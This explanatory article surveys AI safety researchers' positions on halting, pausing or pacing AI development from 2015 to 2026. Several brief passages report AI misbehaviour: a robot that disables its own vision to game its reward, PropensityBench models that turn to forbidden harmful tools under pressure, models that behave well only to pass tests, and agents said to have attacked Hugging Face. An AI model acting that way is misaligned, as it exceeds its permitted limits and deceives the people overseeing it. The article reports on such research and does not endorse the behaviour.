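# Do AI Safety Researchers Want to Stop AI Research? Slowdown Proposals and the Line Between Safety and Capabilities Work

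## What do "AI safety work" and "capabilities work" mean?

AI safety research is work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether from misuse, accidents or people losing control of a system. Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. Both developed within machine learning, in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of having engineers write it line by line. They share methods, employers and often people. Outsiders still tend to picture two camps, and they ask safety researchers whether they want capabilities research to stop.

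*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is one of the best-known early descriptions of AI safety work. It deals with accidents, in which a designer has one task in mind and the finished system does something harmful and unexpected. Its running example is a robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean. If its reward depends on an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none. Neither failure requires a superhuman machine, and Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios often made the discussion less precise. The term "AI safety" now also covers deliberate misuse.

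### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is built on a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes those numbers in small steps until the outputs improve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with input from over 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. It divides the work into stages, which overlap in practice.

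Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. They then begin pretraining. This is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but hasn't been trained to behave in any particular way.

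Further training, or post-training, shapes the base model for use. Developers may train it on chosen examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can depend on which answers people prefer or on an automated check, such as whether a piece of code works. Developers alternate between this training and tests until the model meets their specification. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and less from size alone. A slowdown proposal that limited only large pretraining runs would therefore still let developers improve models in these other ways.

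Engineers then build the model into a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other tools. Part of the added software is "scaffolding", which lets a model plan and act over many steps. The company can deploy the result internally, for its own staff, or externally, for customers. For external release, it can provide access through its servers or publish "open weights", which anyone can download and the company can't recall once they are released. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know little about how companies use models internally.

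Both kinds of work enter at nearly every one of these stages.

| Stage | Typical capabilities work | Typical safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Data and pretraining | Better data, longer runs, more chips | Removing material that contains dangerous knowledge |
| Further training | Reinforcement learning on maths and code | Training the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Testing | Measuring skill at coding or science | Checking for help with weapons or cyberattacks |
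| Internal use | Having the model write code for its successor | Restricting and watching what the model can do |
| Release and after | Adding tools, updating knowledge | Filtering harmful inputs and outputs, monitoring for misuse |

Developers deliberately spread safety work across the stages. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy called "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that if one fails, the others still work.

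### Clear cases and a mixed one

Some work is clearly capabilities research. One example is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which helped to produce the systems that reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. Another is distillation, in which developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student gains much of the teacher's skill at far lower cost, so the definition of capabilities research has to include "more cheaply".

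A filter that blocks harmful requests is safety work because it does not make the model more capable. Testing whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon is also safety work. In 2025, several companies ran such tests, could not rule out that their models could help, and released them with extra safeguards.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is both safety work and capabilities work. Human raters compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. If raters mark down dangerous answers, the model gives fewer of them. But raters also prefer answers that follow instructions and solve the problem, so the same procedure makes the product more useful. The textbook chapter *Safety and General Capabilities* uses the term "capabilities externalities" for increases in general ability, like this one, that safety research causes as a by-product. People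 disagree about whether such cases are rare enough to maintain the distinction between safety and capabilities work.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

AI researchers distinguish a system's capabilities, meaning what it can do, from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Demonstrating a capability doesn't establish a propensity, just as watching a locksmith pick locks doesn't show whether he would burgle a house. A dangerous capability is one that could cause large-scale harm if someone misused it or if the system used it without authorisation. The standard example is skill at cyberattacks.

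*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) includes biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits among propensities. The propensity that matters most for safety is alignment, the degree to which a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend.

Testing what an AI system can do is different from testing how it tends to behave. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends assessing dangerous capabilities to learn what hazards a system poses, and propensities to learn how likely the harm is. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) predicted that alignment would be harder to test than capabilities. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it will behave well requires assurance across a wide range of situations, including ones in which the model might behave well only to pass the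 test.

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure propensity on its own. They gave each model a task and two simulated tools, one safe and one harmful, and told it that both would achieve the same result. The instructions warned against the harmful tool and spelled out the consequences of using it. Every valid call to the safe tool then returned an error. The researchers added six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, money trouble and scarce resources, and counted how often the model turned to the harmful tool. The rates varied widely across 5,874 tasks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (a model copying or spreading itself). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0% under pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers changed only the harmful tool's name, to an innocent-sounding one.

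These numbers do not measure how often the models would cause harm in ordinary work, because the permitted route was always broken by design and the tools were fake. The models also date from 2025. The finding more likely to last is that a model's general capability was only weakly related to its propensity for harmful behavior. So evidence that systems are becoming more capable is not by itself evidence that they are behaving worse, or vice versa.

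### Who counts as a safety researcher

AI safety researchers mainly work at universities, non-profit organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and in safety teams at AI companies. Company researchers can study models that no one outside the company has used, but they depend on an employer that has incentives to keep important information proprietary, as Bengio and colleagues note of developers generally. Academics have more freedom to publish but usually have less access to models.

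It is hard to establish what these people believe. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a project that interviewed 17 AI safety experts, started from the premise that many opinions in the field are unpublished and exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversation. Seventeen interviews are too few to represent the field, but unpublished opinions do make it hard to infer safety researchers' views from a handful of open letters.

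A company executive's statements about AI safety should be read differently from a researcher's, even if the executive used to do research. Dario Amodei was at Google Brain when he co-wrote the 2016 paper on accidents, and he is now chief executive of Anthropic, which builds frontier models. He may be sincere in what he says about slowing down, but his company has a stake in the question, which could bias him in either direction. A slowdown that binds every developer could help a company that is ahead, while one that binds only Anthropic would badly hurt it. It is sensible to treat an executive's words as evidence of what the company will say in public, and to look elsewhere for evidence of what it does.

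News reports can blur this distinction. In July 2026, staff at the large AI companies signed a public letter about pacing AI development. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, described the signatories as more than 1,000 employees, including vice presidents. Shivam called them researchers in the headline of *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* and listed Amodei among them. Many people at these companies do capabilities research, and some do no research at all. The letter is good evidence that concern extends well beyond safety teams, but it is not a poll of safety researchers.

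Campaigners also need to be treated separately, because their job is to win support for a demand. PauseAI, a campaign group, says it primarily wants an international pause enforced by treaty. That is strong evidence of what PauseAI wants, but weak evidence of what people in laboratories want. Some people and organisations do both research and campaigning, so it helps to ask which role they are speaking in.

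### Halt, pause, pacing and delayed release

News reports use "slowdown" for several proposals that would stop quite different things.

A **halt** is an open-ended stop to a specified kind of AI development, usually lasting until developers meet some safety condition. It stops the creation of new models of that kind. Unless the proposal adds further restrictions, people can keep using existing models and doing other AI research.

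A **pause** has a time limit, or ends when someone has taken a stated step. The best-known proposal for one is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, organised in March 2023. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter requested six months without training any model larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable, and did not request an end to AI research and development in general or the withdrawal of products already on the market. In practice, a pause can be nearly the same as a halt if the step that would end it is vague or very hard to take.

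**Pacing** means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. Companies still train and release models, but capabilities advance more slowly. In *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, a New York Times report, Isaac (2026) quoted Amodei's description of pacing: "Progress will still seem fast". The July 2026 letter was a request for the means to pace development, which is weaker than a request for pacing itself. Shivam reported that the letter was not a call to pause, though the CBS News headline, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026), gave a stronger impression.

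A **delayed release** comes last in the chain and stops the least. The company has already trained the model and withholds it from customers for a time. This can protect the public from misuse of that model, but it might not slow capabilities research at all, since the company's staff may keep using the model, including to build the next one.

### The older answer

In 2015 the writer Scott Alexander reviewed what prominent AI researchers had said about the risks. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, reproduced his conclusion. Sceptics, he found, kept making two points: that AI was nowhere near human-level intelligence, and that only an idiot would demand bans on AI research. Alexander agreed with both, and said that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. Over time a further thought joined these, that safety-minded people were the right ones to have working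 on the problem and were not themselves adding to the danger. Put together, the older answer makes three claims:

1. Safety researchers do not seek to stop AI research.
2. Safety researchers are far from risky capabilities and best placed to make systems safe.
3. Current systems are far from dangerous abilities.

The claim about what researchers want concerns their stated aims, so letters, surveys and interviews can test it. Such a test has to track who signed and whether they asked for a halt or something milder. Alexander's evidence was his own reading of a list he picked, limited to eminent researchers who had made strong statements about the risk. It may also have depended on when he wrote, since someone who opposes a ban because the danger is remote has a reason to reconsider if the danger comes closer.

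The claim that safety researchers are both well placed and far from risky capabilities combines two ideas that are in tension. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists arguments against slowing down. One is that capabilities research teaches skills useful for alignment. Another is that safety work probably goes best just before someone builds the risky system, so the best plan might be to get close to dangerous AI and then stop. On either argument, safety researchers are well placed because they are near risky capabilities, so anyone who also says they are far from them has to explain where the advantage comes from.

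The claim about current systems concerns what they can do, not what they tend to do. It also differs from Alexander's point about human-level intelligence, because a system could be dangerously good at hacking and still be very bad at running an office. Whether a system is capable enough to cause harm can also depend on the type of harm. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently, but they also reported that several developers could not rule out that their newest models would help novices develop biological weapons.

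## Did AI safety researchers ask for AI research to stop before 2026?

In 2015, Scott Alexander wrote that the leaders of the AI risk movement opposed a ban on AI research. Consistent with this, they publicly asked for more safety research, not less AI research. That began to change at the end of 2022. By the end of 2025, some well-known safety researchers had asked for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, and others had asked for a halt with no end date. None of the major letters included a request to stop all AI research, and some safety researchers opposed even the narrower requests.

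### 2015 and 2016: more safety research

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, also organised an earlier open letter with a much milder request. Galef (2015) announced it in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* on 11 January 2015. Over 70 AI scientists and AI safety researchers had signed by then, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The counter on the letter's page has since reached 11,251 signatures.

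The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended "expanded research" on keeping increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial, and stated that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It assumed that capabilities would keep growing and proposed no limit on that growth.

The founders of DeepMind signed, as did the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory. So did Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Katja Grace of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worried about AI causing human extinction for longer than almost any other organisation. The letter was acceptable both to people building AI as fast as they could and to people who feared the result, which suggests that it required little of the builders.

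The 2016 paper on accidents was similar in spirit. Of its six authors, three worked at Google Brain and one at OpenAI. Amodei and colleagues expected AI to be "overwhelmingly beneficial for humanity" and proposed five problems for other machine learning researchers to work on. The vase and the disabled camera illustrate two of them. The other three were how to supervise a system when checking its work often is too expensive, how to let it explore without causing a disaster (the robot shouldn't try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet), and how to keep it reliable in conditions unlike its training. They suggested experiments for each problem, which would require working AI systems.

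### Why hardly anyone proposed a slowdown

Someone who signed a letter about safety research might still have welcomed a slowdown, since some people had practical reasons for not proposing one.

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Katja Grace quotes in her essay for AI Impacts, gave two reasons not to push for slower AI research. He expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected the attempt to do damage, because AI researchers would come to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Scott Alexander had raised a related worry, that campaigning for slower progress would betray friends in capabilities research whose goodwill the safety community needed.

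Participants in early online discussions feared the same backlash. They pointed out that AI researchers had far more power than AI safety supporters. Some of those researchers thought safety was stupid but harmless, and others thought it was important but wanted to carry on with AI research anyway. An open campaign to slow them down might turn both groups hostile. People also said at the time that, by this argument, anyone who really was trying to slow AI research would avoid saying so on a public forum.

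Others thought a slowdown was a poor use of effort even if it could be achieved, partly because it might increase the risk. If there is a 60% chance that slowing AI would reduce the risk and a 40% chance that it would increase the risk by the same amount, the expected benefit is only a fifth (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2) of what it would be if the reduction were certain. General AI research was also orders of magnitude larger than safety research, so the same effort would make a much bigger proportional difference to safety research.

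One objection was that the general AI field was so large that a small cut to it would outweigh a large expansion of safety research. Cutting a $10 billion field by 1% removes $100 million of work, while multiplying a $1 million safety field by ten adds only $9 million. The reply was that research has diminishing returns, so the first few million dollars in a small field achieve far more than the last few million in a huge one.

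Only the 60:40 argument raises doubt about whether slower progress would be good. Someone who badly wanted a slowdown but saw no way to get it could have made all the others. So safety researchers' silence in these years is weak evidence about what they privately hoped for.

### Katja Grace's essay of December 2022

Grace broke that silence on 22 December 2022 with *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She complained that people who feared AI might kill everyone would spend a decade trying to design a perfectly good superhuman machine, yet dismissed coordinating to avoid building a bad one as hopelessly ambitious. She had no strong view on whether anyone should slow any AI research, though her first guess was "probably", and she wanted people to think about it before rejecting it.

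In her AI Impacts essay, Grace counted three different things as slowing down dangerous AI:

- reducing the speed of AI progress in general, as a fall in funding would;
- moving effort away from work that leads more directly to risky outcomes, as might happen if researchers and funders grew worried about very large models;
- halting particular categories of work until people can be strongly confident that they are safe, which for some systems might mean never.

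Different proposals are easy to confuse when someone asks whether safety researchers want to "slow AI". A person could want to move money out of very large models and stop one dangerous kind of system, and still want AI research as a whole to grow.

Grace acknowledged that people in the field already discussed some of this under other names. They talked about differential progress, which means advancing protective knowledge faster than the knowledge that creates the danger. They also tried not to speed AI up and planned for coordination later, such as at deployment. She thought they were neglecting the option of slowing AI now and saying so.

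She suspected that some of the reluctance had little to do with strategy. Some people hoped to live to see the benefits of advanced AI, or found building minds too interesting to give up. Others disliked opposing someone else's work, or heard "slow down" and thought of sabotage. The actions she had in mind were mostly milder, such as not spending one's career advancing AI, persuading funders not to advance it either, restricting the supply of computing power, or agreeing on precautions in advance, as biologists did for genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in 1975.

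Her account of the field's mood comes from her own conversations, and she said people elsewhere might have had different ones. It is good evidence that a well-connected researcher found the subject close to taboo in late 2022. She also noticed that people tended to move towards her view when she argued with them.

### The pause letter of March 2023

The first widely signed request for a slowdown came three months later. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If the labs couldn't arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

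The organisers wanted AI researchers to refocus on making existing powerful systems more accurate, robust, interpretable and aligned, among other things, rather than pause altogether. Making a system more accurate usually makes it more capable, so the signatories were inviting some capabilities research to continue during the pause.

In its answers to common questions, dated 31 March, the Future of Life Institute said it hoped that competing companies would use the six months to coordinate, and it conceded that the new regulators and audits it wanted would take longer. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Because there is no agreed unit for GPT-4's "power", the institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy. The letter said that the new protocols should make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", but it didn't make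 that a condition for ending the pause. It asked for a pause rather than a halt, although "at least" six months left the length open.

It is less clear that the request came from AI safety researchers. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused non-profits. The other signatories first saw it when they were asked to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The count later reached 31,810. Some early names were false because the letter leaked before its planned release and people maliciously added others' names. The institute said it had improved its checks, but it vouched only for the names at the top of the list.

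The reaction was quick and mixed. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported on 31 March that four experts whose work the letter cited had expressed concern about it. An American policy group asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. The pause never happened. Developers went on to train systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

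Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In his Time magazine essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. Even this would have stopped only one kind of AI work, though a central one. Mati shared both texts with a wider audience in *Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments*, but added that it would probably have been harmful for a few labs to pause on their own.

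### A statement that asked for no pause

On 30 May, two months after the letter, another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not propose a pause, a law or any other measure.

The May statement brought in people who had not signed the March letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, and noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. The organisers checked signatures by email or personal contact, so the list is more reliable than the March one. In March the Future of Life Institute had said it believed that the leaders of such companies would like a pause but felt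 competitive pressure to carry on. Their signatures in May don't show whether the institute was right, because an executive could sign the statement while wanting a pause, opposing one, or hoping that governments would regulate everybody.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz signed the May sentence but not the March letter. Posting as thezvi, he argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) that the letter had done lasting harm. He wrote that people had used it for years to mock anyone who thought advanced AI might be dangerous, by claiming that all such people must have wanted a pause, when in his view most hadn't.

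### Did safety researchers hide a wish to stop?

Leahy believed nearly the opposite. In a forum post from the autumn of 2023, Leahy and Gabe accused much of the AI safety community of hiding what it wanted. They said that too many of the people they had talked to thought it would be great, but infeasible, to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any task as well as people can). These people believed that saying so in public would lose them influence over the things that are feasible, so they thought it better to be "tactical" while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Gabe called this lying for personal gain.

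Leahy and Gabe's main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company commits to stated safety measures as its models become more capable. They claimed that many safety people praised these policies in public while privately believing that all such progress should stop. As a result, they said, politicians and others told them they were a minority even within AI safety. They said they had seen very few people consistently call for a stop in public, and named Yudkowsky and Soares as the clearest examples.

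Readers made two replies. One was that supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 because it might pass, provided they don't deny wanting $20. In the other reply, a reader asked whether most people in the safety teams of AI companies, or at the funder Open Philanthropy, really believed that all progress should stop. If they didn't, their silence needed no explanation, and the accuser would be mistaking honest disagreement for secret dishonesty.

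Leahy and Gabe didn't say how many private conversations they relied on, so outsiders can't tell how common the concealment was. But the reasoning they described was real, since people in the field had recommended much the same caution in online discussions years earlier.

Another reader defended their suspicion by pointing to the chief executives. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator asked OpenAI's Sam Altman about his past remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman talked about jobs and, when pressed, said he feared causing "significant harm to the world". This suggests that Altman played down a risk under questioning, which matters, but it isn't evidence that he or anyone on a safety team secretly wanted to stop AI research.

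### Seventeen interviews

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews Euan McLean held with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, in the year after the pause letter. When he asked how the field might prevent a catastrophe, three argued for slowing AI development in some way, and one opposed it. When he asked what mistakes the field had made, three said that advocating a pause was bad, while one favoured a pause. The subject didn't come up with everyone, so the remaining interviewees may have held either view.

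Researchers' views on a pause depended on more than how fast they wanted AI to advance. Alex Turner would have preferred a slower natural pace but rejected the pause proposals as a panicked response to threat models he considered baseless. Ben Cottier wanted to buy time because he wasn't optimistic about finding a good alignment strategy quickly. Nora Belrose objected to pausing partly because it would leave alignment researchers testing their ideas on weak models.

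Regulation had more support. Seven interviewees wanted policy to govern AI development, and the most common suggestion was mandatory safety tests before a company could deploy a new model. Two others said they were unenthusiastic about regulation. Some people who never mentioned a pause still asked for testing rules, which can also slow developers down.

McLean chose his interviewees partly for diversity of opinion, so it is unsurprising that they split, and the proportions are not a reliable measure of opinion among safety researchers. His sample includes no one from MIRI, whose leaders had made the most drastic demand, because the several people he approached there were unavailable.

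### 2025: calls to prohibit superintelligence

MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, repeated that demand to a much larger audience in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that using anything like present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone. They called for an international halt to AI development before it reached that point, and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty to bring one about. Yudkowsky and Soares had both signed the 2015 letter, which asked for more safety research.

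The next month, a broader coalition signed a shorter request, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg and AFP (*Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest*, 2025) date its launch to 22 October 2025, although the organisers' own web pages now carry other dates.

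Both conditions have to hold, and there is no time limit. The statement therefore asks for a halt on one kind of AI, whereas the 2023 letter asked for a pause on the largest training runs. The scope of the halt depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. The statement's preamble defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release published for the institute, sets a lower threshold of "most" cognitive tasks.

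The organisers and their allies described the statement differently. In the same release, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that experts want to "ban" superintelligence. Russell, who had signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and compared it to requiring adequate safety measures. The wording fits Tegmark's description better, since it calls for prohibiting development until the conditions are met. Russell's point is that anyone would ask for such conditions on a technology whose developers say it might cause human extinction.

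Signature counts vary by date and source. AFP reported more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities at the launch, and the Future of Life Institute announced over 15,000 signatures the same day. The statement's site has since shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's list of its open letters has shown 134,015. Members of the public can sign, so these totals don't measure opinion among safety researchers. The names of individual researchers are more informative. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Russell were among the first signatories, and all three had signed the 2015 letter too.

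Critics and supporters disagreed about how much research the prohibition would stop. The policy writer Dean Ball objected to the condition that superintelligence must first be shown to be safe, because he couldn't see how existing research could proceed under it. thezvi read the prohibition far more narrowly, as a demand not to build anything that might plausibly be superintelligence under present conditions. He added that several of the loudest critics thought superintelligence was many years away, and that if they were right, a reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development for the next few years.

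## What do AI safety researchers ask for now?

By December 2026, people worried about AI were asking for measures ranging from a worldwide halt that might last decades to better supervision of risky models. Some safety researchers opposed any slowdown. Even the most drastic proposal would leave existing AI systems in use and let some AI research continue. Many supporters of the milder proposals work for AI companies, and not all of them do safety research.

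| Position | Main holders | Request | What it would leave alone | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Governance researchers at MIRI | A treaty against large training runs and research on more capable general AI | Existing models, small training runs, specialised AI such as self-driving cars | When alignment methods have a proven record, perhaps after decades |
| Pause | The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress | An early pause in AI research and development while seeking a deal with China | Use of existing models | When a deal replaces it, or when talks fail and China races on |
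| Pacing | Dario Amodei; over 1,000 company employees asked for the means to do it | Slower gains in capability, backed by law | Training and releases, at a slower rate | No stated end point |
| Isolation and oversight | Scientists from 34 countries | Keeping the most advanced models off outside networks at first, under independent supervision | Training of new models | No stated end point for the supervision |
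| No slowdown | Some safety researchers | Continued development alongside safety work | All capabilities research | Does not apply |

### A halt on the way to superintelligence

MIRI's leaders called for an international halt in their 2025 book. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others (2025) drafted a proposed agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. They presented it as a way to carry out the prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement's signatories did not sign the draft, so their signatures don't show support for its terms.

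The draft measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of arithmetic steps it takes. It sets these limits:

- Nobody could carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval, accept monitoring and use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers would need no approval.
- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement could not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

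These limits would prohibit training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum. People could still use existing models like it. The separate limit on further training matters because a limit on pretraining alone would let developers keep training existing models without restriction.

Governments would enforce the limits by finding and tracking AI chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP on an unmonitored cluster of that size would take about two years. It would take longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

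Limits on computing power would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve in five years what takes about 240 times as much today. They worry more about sudden advances, which might come with little warning. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself, according to the same estimate.

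The draft would therefore also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Its definition of frontier methods includes network designs, training algorithms and ways of generating data. It excludes better prompting, which doesn't change the trained model. Of the proposals in the table, this restriction is closest to what outsiders mean when they ask whether safety researchers want to stop AI research. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope the restrictions would do almost no damage outside AI, but accept that they might have to be fairly broad within the field. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for officials to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers.

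The United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council. Both would have to agree to any changes, so either could keep the halt in place. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips, and if sanctions failed, members could take other steps to disrupt a project aimed at superintelligence.

The conditions for ending the halt are open to debate. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might wait for a strong alignment field with several years of success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Development might then resume in one globally monitored project. They think a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might be too short.

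They acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also say governments don't yet have the political will for it, and suggest starting with transparency measures. The draft is better read as their long-term goal than as something they expect governments to sign soon.

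### A pause first, then a deal with China

The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, before any treaty exists, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to get an international slowdown. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which set out this position on 1 December 2026, names the MIRI draft as one deal they might aim for.

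If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, the group would resume development. It would go as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. Unlike MIRI's halt, then, this pause could end without anyone having made AI safe, although both groups want to prevent dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely.

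The fallback matters because a pause by one country might not gain much time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a pause without a deal would not meet his own standard.

Lifland also supports several weaker measures, including mandatory testing, outside evaluators working inside companies, and waiting periods before companies use new models for AI research. He states his stronger preference openly in the same post.

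### Pacing without a stop

Company employees made a more modest request in their July 2026 letter. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", Gold reported. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". The government could do everything they asked without slowing any company, so they did not need to set a condition for ending a slowdown.

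The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's cofounders. John Schulman, who cofounded OpenAI and later started the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to begin designing these mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of pacing, and Meta declined to comment.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. He hadn't signed the 2023 pause letter. He explained that models at that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks (The Indian Express, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower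 AI race*).

*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, describes Amodei's three-step plan. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the plan's general direction.

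Amodei hoped that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on alignment. Lifland doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping with the research. If Lifland is right, Amodei's slowdown would end before anyone knew how to do it.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He proposed a law based on five principles:

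- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A new model significantly more capable than earlier ones would face a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use it to improve future models.
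- Models that reached certain levels of capability could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

Under this law, the government could block a company from training a model, using it internally, or releasing it if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei's version of pacing could therefore stop individual projects. But a project could go ahead unless it failed to meet the requirements, whereas a pause would stop all covered projects for as long as it lasted.

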